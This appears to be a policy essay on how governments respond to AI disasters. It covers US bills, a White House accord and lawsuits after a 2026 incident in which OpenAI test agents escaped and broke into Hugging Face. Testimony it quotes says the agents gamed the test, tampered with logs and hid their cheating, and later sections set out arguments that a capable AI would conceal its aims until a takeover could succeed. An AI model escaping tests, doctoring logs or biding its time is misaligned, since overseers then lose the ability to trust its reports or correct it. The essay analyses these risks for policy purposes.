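Some people who want stricter AI regulation fear that a disaster would produce the wrong kind. A commenter on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expected Congress to ban or require whatever made sense to its members, which might accidentally outlaw several promising approaches to safety. For instance, a ban on training deceptive models could stop researchers from building one to test whether they can detect deception. The commenter also feared that once a law existed, many researchers would stop thinking about the ethics of their work and treat safety as one more procedure for getting funding.

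Another commenter thought that Congress might stop the public from buying powerful computer chips while AI laboratories carried on as before. A third suggested that people might treat the first disaster as the upper limit of what AI could do. Both would be examples of what Romano calls regulation aimed at yesterday's problem. These are guesses, but the West explosion shows that a government can fail to address even the problem that a disaster revealed.

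Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, object to drastic restrictions on AI more generally. They consider a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it does three things:

- restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated the harm;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- bypasses the normal process of making law, for example through an emergency order.

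The United States restricted encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals, and the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a senator's draft bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Congress can therefore correct a hasty proposal before it becomes law if it takes the time.

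Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would work for long. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, or screen orders for synthetic DNA so that criminals cannot easily make a virus. These measures would help whether or not an attack involved AI.

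Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest against restrictions meant to prevent misuse by criminals. If a company's own system caused the disaster, a law restricting similar systems would no longer be extraordinary by most of their criteria, because the harm would already have happened and the burden would fall on the industry responsible. Safer hospitals and DNA screening also might not contain an AI system that was working against its developers. Resilience has a political weakness too, which Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It requires money and cooperation from many agencies, while restricting a few companies is simpler and more satisfying to an angry public.

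### What imperfect rules can still do

In the discussion of the LessWrong post, lc suggested that clumsy rules might do more than cause a short delay. Someone had predicted that AI companies would respond to a ban by becoming more secretive and tightening their security, and lc thought some of this would make the companies safer as well as slower. Another participant expected that new projects would eventually start in other countries or in secret, with a lower chance of making AI safe. A delay helps most if someone uses it to improve safety and if the rules cover the places where the work could move.

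Imperfect rules can also create an agency that deals with later dangers. The 1938 drug law responded to a poisonous solvent, but it also gave Frances Kelsey the power to hold back thalidomide 22 years later, which a ban on the solvent alone would not have done. Coffee makes the more modest claim that what remained of the Dodd-Frank financial rules in 2018 was still clearly better than what came before.

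This is a reason to give an AI agency broad powers rather than a list of forbidden techniques, since the next accident may not resemble the first. However, officials may not use those powers. The EPA could have added ammonium nitrate to its list without a new law, but six years after the explosion in West it still had not.

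## How have governments responded to AI incidents so far?

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which OpenAI had not intended.

The attack tests the middle steps of the countercase, in which people notice an AI accident and blame AI for it, and governments then respond with decisive regulation. It is a mild test because the attack caused no known deaths or injuries. By 6 December, the White House had obtained promises from six companies and members of Congress had written several bills, but there was still no binding federal rule. In some smaller cases, officials stopped an AI product within weeks.

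### A kill switch bill in two days

OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Klonick, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, 2026). On 23 July two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

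The bill targets a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed the bill, Homeland Security could issue emergency orders to AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could with power companies in 1979.

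However, the bill might not have covered the July attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out its terms:

- training the system must cost more than $100 million in computing;
- the operator must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year;
- companies must report an incident within 15 days, but only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave);
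- fines reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The July attack began inside a structured test, and one of the models involved had not been released, so it would have had no sales to count. A lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents reached another company's computers, but the bill's text is unclear. The chemical accident rule that the government revised after the explosion in West, Texas, had a similar gap. Lieu and Moran may have drafted much of their bill before OpenAI's announcement, which would explain why it came so quickly and why it fits the attack poorly.

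According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the head of Hugging Face wanted companies to be required to report attacks by AI agents publicly, but stopped short of supporting the bill. He did not ask for a kill switch either. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

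### The Senate talks in September

Congress was already working on AI before July. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

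For a few days in September, the Senate looked likely to move faster. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Their draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models, and it would have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

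The political momentum did not last. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of three Senate proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, had a timetable for a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections. By 29 September, the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

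Two senators tried to get around the delay by using a procedure that lets the Senate skip its usual steps if nobody objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican had objected to an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. An earlier attempt to speed up the Republican John Kennedy's bill had failed in the same way, according to a post on an investment blog, *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (Mark, 2026).

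On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", with the July attack as its main example. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents and that about 1,200 of them had shared a message board. They had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

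Marius Hobbhahn, whose 2022 story imagined officials failing to pass any foundational legislation before 2030, also testified. He now runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and he told the senators, "These are our warning shots." He wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development, and stronger monitoring. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, also favoured making developers pay for damage. Kurt Gaudette, from the security firm Dragos, wanted better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact for companies under attack.

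This variety of remedies fits Birkland's hypothesis that proposals multiply soon after an event. The senators also disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate freely.

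### The White House and self-policing

President Donald Trump's language changed more than his policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

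Trump says top tech firms have signed a voluntary accord to police their own AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

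In October 2026 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force planned a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

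The companies later agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to set up an in-house team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a schedule for its technical controls. By the end of January, each is to have basic standards for those controls, and will try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance.

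The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. American power companies also began inspecting themselves after Three Mile Island, but unlike the AI companies, they needed a license from a regulator. Britain's voluntary scheme for new medicines, which made a law less urgent, may be a closer precedent. If the AI companies keep their promises, Congress may likewise feel less pressure to pass a law.

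### The lawsuits

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court. Liu reports that the group accuses the company of breaking the state's computer-access law and wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit was without merit but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

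California sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A court order would be binding, unlike the White House accord, and a judge can issue one without waiting for Congress. But the injunction in the September case would mostly require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it, and would not cover its competitors. Courts also have to apply rules written for people to AI agents. Ohm told the senators that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, and he expected a lot of confusing case law unless legislators wrote clearer laws.

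### The bills on the table in December

By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
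|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

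Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government has more influence over releases than the voluntary accord suggests, but a company that defied the government would not clearly be breaking any law.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the countercase predicts. The regulator could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If AI time horizons doubled every four months, the rate METR has reported, they would grow about 23-fold in that time.

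The draft would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Even a requirement to test before internal use might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents escaped during a test. To prevent a repeat, a rule would have to govern how companies run dangerous tests, for example by requiring them to disconnect the test environment from the internet.

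### What the public wanted

Americans favoured stricter rules well before July. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey the next spring, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development.

After the attack, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll by their own publication in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

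These polls used different questions, so we can't tell from them how much of the concern dates from July. Pew has asked one question repeatedly, and its results suggest that worry can rise without a disaster. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was still about 50% in 2025. So a lack of public support doesn't explain why Congress had passed no law before the attack. Voters may care more about other subjects, and most can hold a view on AI for years without it affecting their vote.

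### Cases in which officials could already act

Regulators have acted much faster when they already had the power to stop an AI product. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority used European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

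In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. The department said that the cars were unsafe, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and that the company had not at first shown it video of the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

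The department could suspend Cruise quickly because the company needed its permission to operate. After an earlier crash with a fire engine that August, it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet. But the department punished only Cruise. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded.

Chatbots had no comparable regulator. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI. His mother sued in October 2024, and the case became widely known. In January 2025 a California senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots. While legislators were considering it, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death.

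Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, about a year after the first lawsuit, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. Legislators acted quickly by the standards of past disasters, but most of the rules let companies keep selling companion chatbots.

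The scandal over Grok, an AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, led to responses in many countries at once. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both used existing powers over online content and lifted their blocks within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

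Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission did the same two weeks later. The British government also hurried to bring into force an offence, approved by Parliament in 2025, of creating sexual images of people without their consent. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill on 13 January that would let victims sue. It had passed a similar bill in 2024, so the text was ready.

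| Case | First binding response | Time | Power that officials used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak, Italy, 2023 | Order to stop processing Italians' data | 10 days | Privacy law |
| Cruise accident, California, 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | 22 days | Control over permits |
| Grok images, Indonesia, 2026 | Block on the service | About two weeks | Control over online content |
| Chatbot-linked suicides, California | New state law, signed October 2025 | About 12 months from the first lawsuit | None specific to chatbots |
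| Hugging Face attack, United States, 2026 | No federal rule by 6 December | More than four months | None specific to advanced AI |

Existing powers explain much of this difference in speed, but officials do not always use them. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots and children. It did not order any of them to stop. Ofcom could have asked a court to block X in Britain, but it began with an investigation.

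How much a country would lose by stopping an AI system also matters. Indonesia and Malaysia gave up little by blocking a foreign company's image tool for a few weeks. Stopping Cruise hurt a Californian company, but its passengers could take other taxis. An order to halt OpenAI's most advanced work would have affected a much larger business, which the US government regards as important in its rivalry with China. So even a regulator with full legal authority might have hesitated in July.

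### State laws that came without a disaster

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and none of these laws followed a single large disaster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor signed a law in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but legislators had almost certainly written it before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

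These laws support Matthew Barnett's view that governments can act while the harm is still small, but they are modest. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer that meets these requirements can keep building more powerful models. California's SB 53 was already in force during the July attack, but it gave no state agency the power to shut down a model, so the state had to go to court.

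### Competing readings of the response to July

The change in legislators' proposals is the best evidence that the attack moved them. In June, the main bipartisan draft in the House would have stopped states from regulating AI for three years. All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place and let the federal government block a dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues call the change on state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

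There were other possible causes besides the attack. Rugaber and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown, and that voters of both parties were opposing data centres. Democrats also won the House in November, which made it easier for them to propose what they wanted.

The bills also lost Republican support as they grew stricter. Obernolte, who had written the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined the revised version by December, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. Matthew Kahn found a similar pattern after environmental disasters. The events of July may therefore have changed what the bills contained more than how many members would vote for them.

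Klonick was more sceptical. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, she argued that the real lesson was how "self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes". The Kill Switch Act gives her argument some support, because a shutdown power helps only once somebody has noticed that a system is out of control, and the bill might not have applied to a test at all. But Painter's later testimony makes it harder to dismiss the attack itself as hype. He said that the agents tampered with logs and disguised how they had completed their tasks, and that breaking into Hugging Face was a by-product of a more ambitious plan.

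Companies can also influence the response by proposing their own laws. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In the opinion piece *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and fears it could close the policy window before Congress passes anything stronger. He thought the window was wide open, but a month earlier reporters in the Senate had called it essentially shut. They could both be right if AI had reached the agenda but no bill had the votes to pass. In the terms used by Nicole Herweg and her colleagues, the agenda window would then be open and the decision window closed.

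Congress may still act. By 6 December, only 138 days had passed since OpenAI's announcement, while the median wait for a statute in the ten historical cases was 16 months. Democrats take control of the House in January, with Lieu in their leadership. But a bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

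## Would an AI disaster come early and visibly enough to prompt action?

A government can act on an AI disaster only if people survive it, recognise what caused it and still have time to respond. Many people who worry about AI doubt that these conditions will be met. Their reasons concern both how people react to signs of danger and how a dangerous AI would behave.

### The missing fire alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even after it made them cough.

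Eliezer Yudkowsky built on this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought people in that position worry more about looking foolish than about wasting their time. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can, and that every sign of it would be open to argument. When a computer beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, for example, people could conclude either that AI was advancing quickly or that Go was easier than experts had thought.

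The essay is about signs that AGI is near, but its reasoning also applies to a disaster with a disputed cause. An official who suspected that an AI had escaped control might keep quiet if colleagues were blaming an ordinary software fault.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure". If a country is careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit number, he wrote, it will not fix the problem after a hundred million of those numbers leak. Equifax had announced its breach weeks earlier, and Congress never passed a major law to prevent a repeat. But his claim is too strong as a general rule, because Congress tightened the drug law within a year of the sulfanilamide poisonings.

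Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people rarely depend on alarms, even in fires. In a rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing fire alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks fear of looking foolish slows people down, but they usually come to accept a danger as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking early.

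Events since then mostly support Grace. Yudkowsky expected sceptics to point out, even in the last years before AGI, that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and public concern has spread without any single alarm. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, jointly raised concerns in July 2026. But there is still no shared understanding that the time has come to act, which was the main thing Yudkowsky said would be missing.

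### Would a dangerous system fail visibly first?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to shut it down. A system able to defeat humanity could also see that a failed attempt would end its chances, so it would behave well until it expected to succeed. Any AI disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system. They also argue that damage would not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

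Good monitoring could make this problem worse, as a participant in one LessWrong discussion pointed out. If developers catch most attempts, an AI that plans ahead has more reason to wait, and the attempt that finally gets past them is more likely to succeed. Another participant replied that the first systems to try would tend to be those that most overestimated their chances. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize.

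*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an EA Forum post, gives three more reasons to expect weaker systems to fail first:

- Developers retrain and replace their models often. A model that expects to lose its goals before it is strong enough to take over may make a desperate attempt early. It might still wait if it thought it could make its successors share those goals.
- AI abilities are uneven. A model could be excellent at hacking and still misjudge some other part of its plan.
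- Progress may be slow or may stall, which would leave more time for partial failures.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 fits this account, since the agents tried to hide their cheating but people found out. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weak systems can fail in public. Their claim is about the systems that matter most, and a failure by today's agents cannot show how a much more capable AI would behave.

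It is also unclear how much time would remain after a visible failure. In an online discussion, a researcher apparently at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, roughly guessed that there was a 12% chance of any warning shot and a 6% chance of one more than six years before AGI transforms or destroys the world. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from the point of no return, which people could pass without noticing. It reports that one researcher, asked what evidence would change their mind, said an AI taking control of a data centre. It suggests that this would probably be too late.

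### Getting used to worse incidents

People may also get used to AI incidents before any of them is serious. In "The Lemoine Effect," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI models was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, others rightly dismiss it, and it is then hard to raise again, even once AI has advanced enough to justify it.

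They note that people used to say the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. By 2025 models had done both in laboratory tests, and most people had paid little attention. The tests were usually contrived, and the models behaved this way only some of the time. The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe follows.

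A failure by a weak AI can also look too inept to frighten anyone. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who compares such a failure to a small child coldly threatening to kill you. Gwern adds that people interpret near misses differently. Some conclude from the Cold War's false alarms that the world was lucky, while others conclude that the danger was never serious because no city was destroyed.

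How seriously people take a warning depends partly on how it is presented. In experiments by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people saw a warming climate as more serious when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. Regulators might likewise get more attention by announcing that a model had crossed a fixed limit than by publishing a series of slightly worse test results. The announcement would still have to reach people, and a separate 2026 post, also called *Warning shots*, argues that it probably wouldn't, because political groups now get their information from such different sources.

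Some sceptics about AI risk say that even a large disaster would barely change their minds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a study, involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They said they would raise this to 1% if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. A sceptic who expected governments to respond firmly could reasonably think that a terrible disaster would make a later catastrophe less likely. The figures also don't measure support for regulation, since a person can support strict rules to prevent another 100,000 deaths without fearing extinction.

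People have not become as used to AI incidents as Yudkowsky and Soares expected. They wrote in 2025 that it would not be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape. The Hugging Face attack was news around the world, although the next attack of the same size may get less attention.

### Can anyone find out what went wrong?

In 1967, a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft. NASA's engineers concluded that it probably started where the spacecraft's door had worn the insulation off a silver-plated wire near a leaky cooling pipe. The pure oxygen in the cabin fed the fire. NASA changed the design, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded.

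Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot do anything similar. Engineers design each part of a rocket, whereas developers train an AI model and do not understand most of what happens inside it. If the model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Chatbots' flattery was still a problem in August 2025, months after news stories had linked it to users' delusions and suicides.

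Investigators can often reconstruct what an AI did, as they did after the July attack, even if they cannot explain why. That may be enough to justify an emergency order. Aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before they had established the cause of the second crash. Not knowing the cause matters more when a government decides whether to lift the order. The FAA could let the MAX fly again once Boeing had fixed the known faults. If nobody can explain why an AI acted as it did, a cautious government might have to keep a halt in place indefinitely, while a less cautious one might accept retraining as a repair.

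### Responses that make the danger worse

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies would reply that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

AI companies already make a version of this argument. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, and said it would keep developing such models because the same abilities were crucial for defence. That is reasonable in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, but it would be much less reassuring after an accident that involved no human attacker.

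A response could also backfire in other ways. One pessimist on LessWrong suggested that the strictest rules might fall on the places and researchers that already took safety most seriously, and that a government might ban private development only to build the technology itself. The same writer argued that people can learn from a disaster how frightened to be, but not what to do. People who had never thought about the problem would have to choose a policy quickly, and might then be stuck with it.

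Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in an odd precedent, the American invasion of Iraq. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks of September 2001 gave them an opportunity even though Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks. Officials who already wanted to stop superintelligence could use a disaster caused by a much simpler AI in the same way. Kingdon would call them policy entrepreneurs.

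### Eight tests for a warning shot

A 2026 framework published on LessWrong combines many of these doubts into eight criteria. It applies seven of them to several kinds of disaster but omits the eighth, whether a response is available, because that depends mostly on what advocates do beforehand.

| Criterion | Meaning | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has to happen | Plausible, since AI already lets more people work on dangerous pathogens | Plausible, though defenders may find the flaws first |
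| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful, because the disease could absorb governments while AI advanced | Plausible, since AI agents already carry out cyberattacks |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | The harm arrives over a short period | Yes | Doubtful, because attacks may worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their beliefs | Yes | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's ability is extraordinary |
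| Attributed | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely | Unlikely at first |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed advocates | Not assessed | Not assessed |

An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking enough to prompt action, but people might never learn that AI had played a part. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that led to the virus, but it might not have kept them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. Meanwhile, people would probably be using AI to look for treatments, which would make them less willing to restrict it.

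An attack on infrastructure would be easier to connect with AI. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code was a clear sign of AI assistance. But people have seen cyberattacks before. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States, to shut down its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but made little lasting impression outside the security community. If a foreign government carried out the attack, the public might also be angry at that country instead of at AI.

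The paper concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. This is a reasonable reading of the two cases, but the criteria are probably too strict to use as a checklist, because an event could fail one or two of them and still change policy. Thalidomide's harm was not sudden, and the *Exxon Valdez* was far from the first tanker to spill oil, yet both disasters led to major laws.

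Backlash is more essential, at least to the strong claim that governments would halt dangerous AI. Both examples also look weakest on backlash, partly because a human attacker is responsible in each. If an AI escaped its developer and did serious damage by itself, there would be fewer people to blame. The paper lists rogue AI among the events that still need study.

### Acting before a disaster

Leaders may act without a disaster if they come to believe that AI could kill them too. People who argue this also say that concern about AI has grown especially quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create support for restrictions without any accident. One reader objected that most people change their beliefs when something visceral happens, not when someone explains a risk to them. The reader thought that realistic scenarios, videos or even a video game could have this effect.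 Matthew Barnett's evidence of early action by governments supports the view that a disaster may not be necessary, although the laws so far are modest.

There is also a practical case for acting early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. It recommends that policymakers use evidence from simulations, tests and historical comparisons, as well as from harms that have already occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom requested this expert advice before he signed SB 53.

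Their main historical example is the early internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, although researchers were already warning about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the network. It copied itself out of control and affected 5% to 10% of those computers within a day. The press covered it widely, and a court convicted Morris under a 1986 law on computer crime. But the security weaknesses remained, and became much harder to fix once businesses and the public depended on the network.

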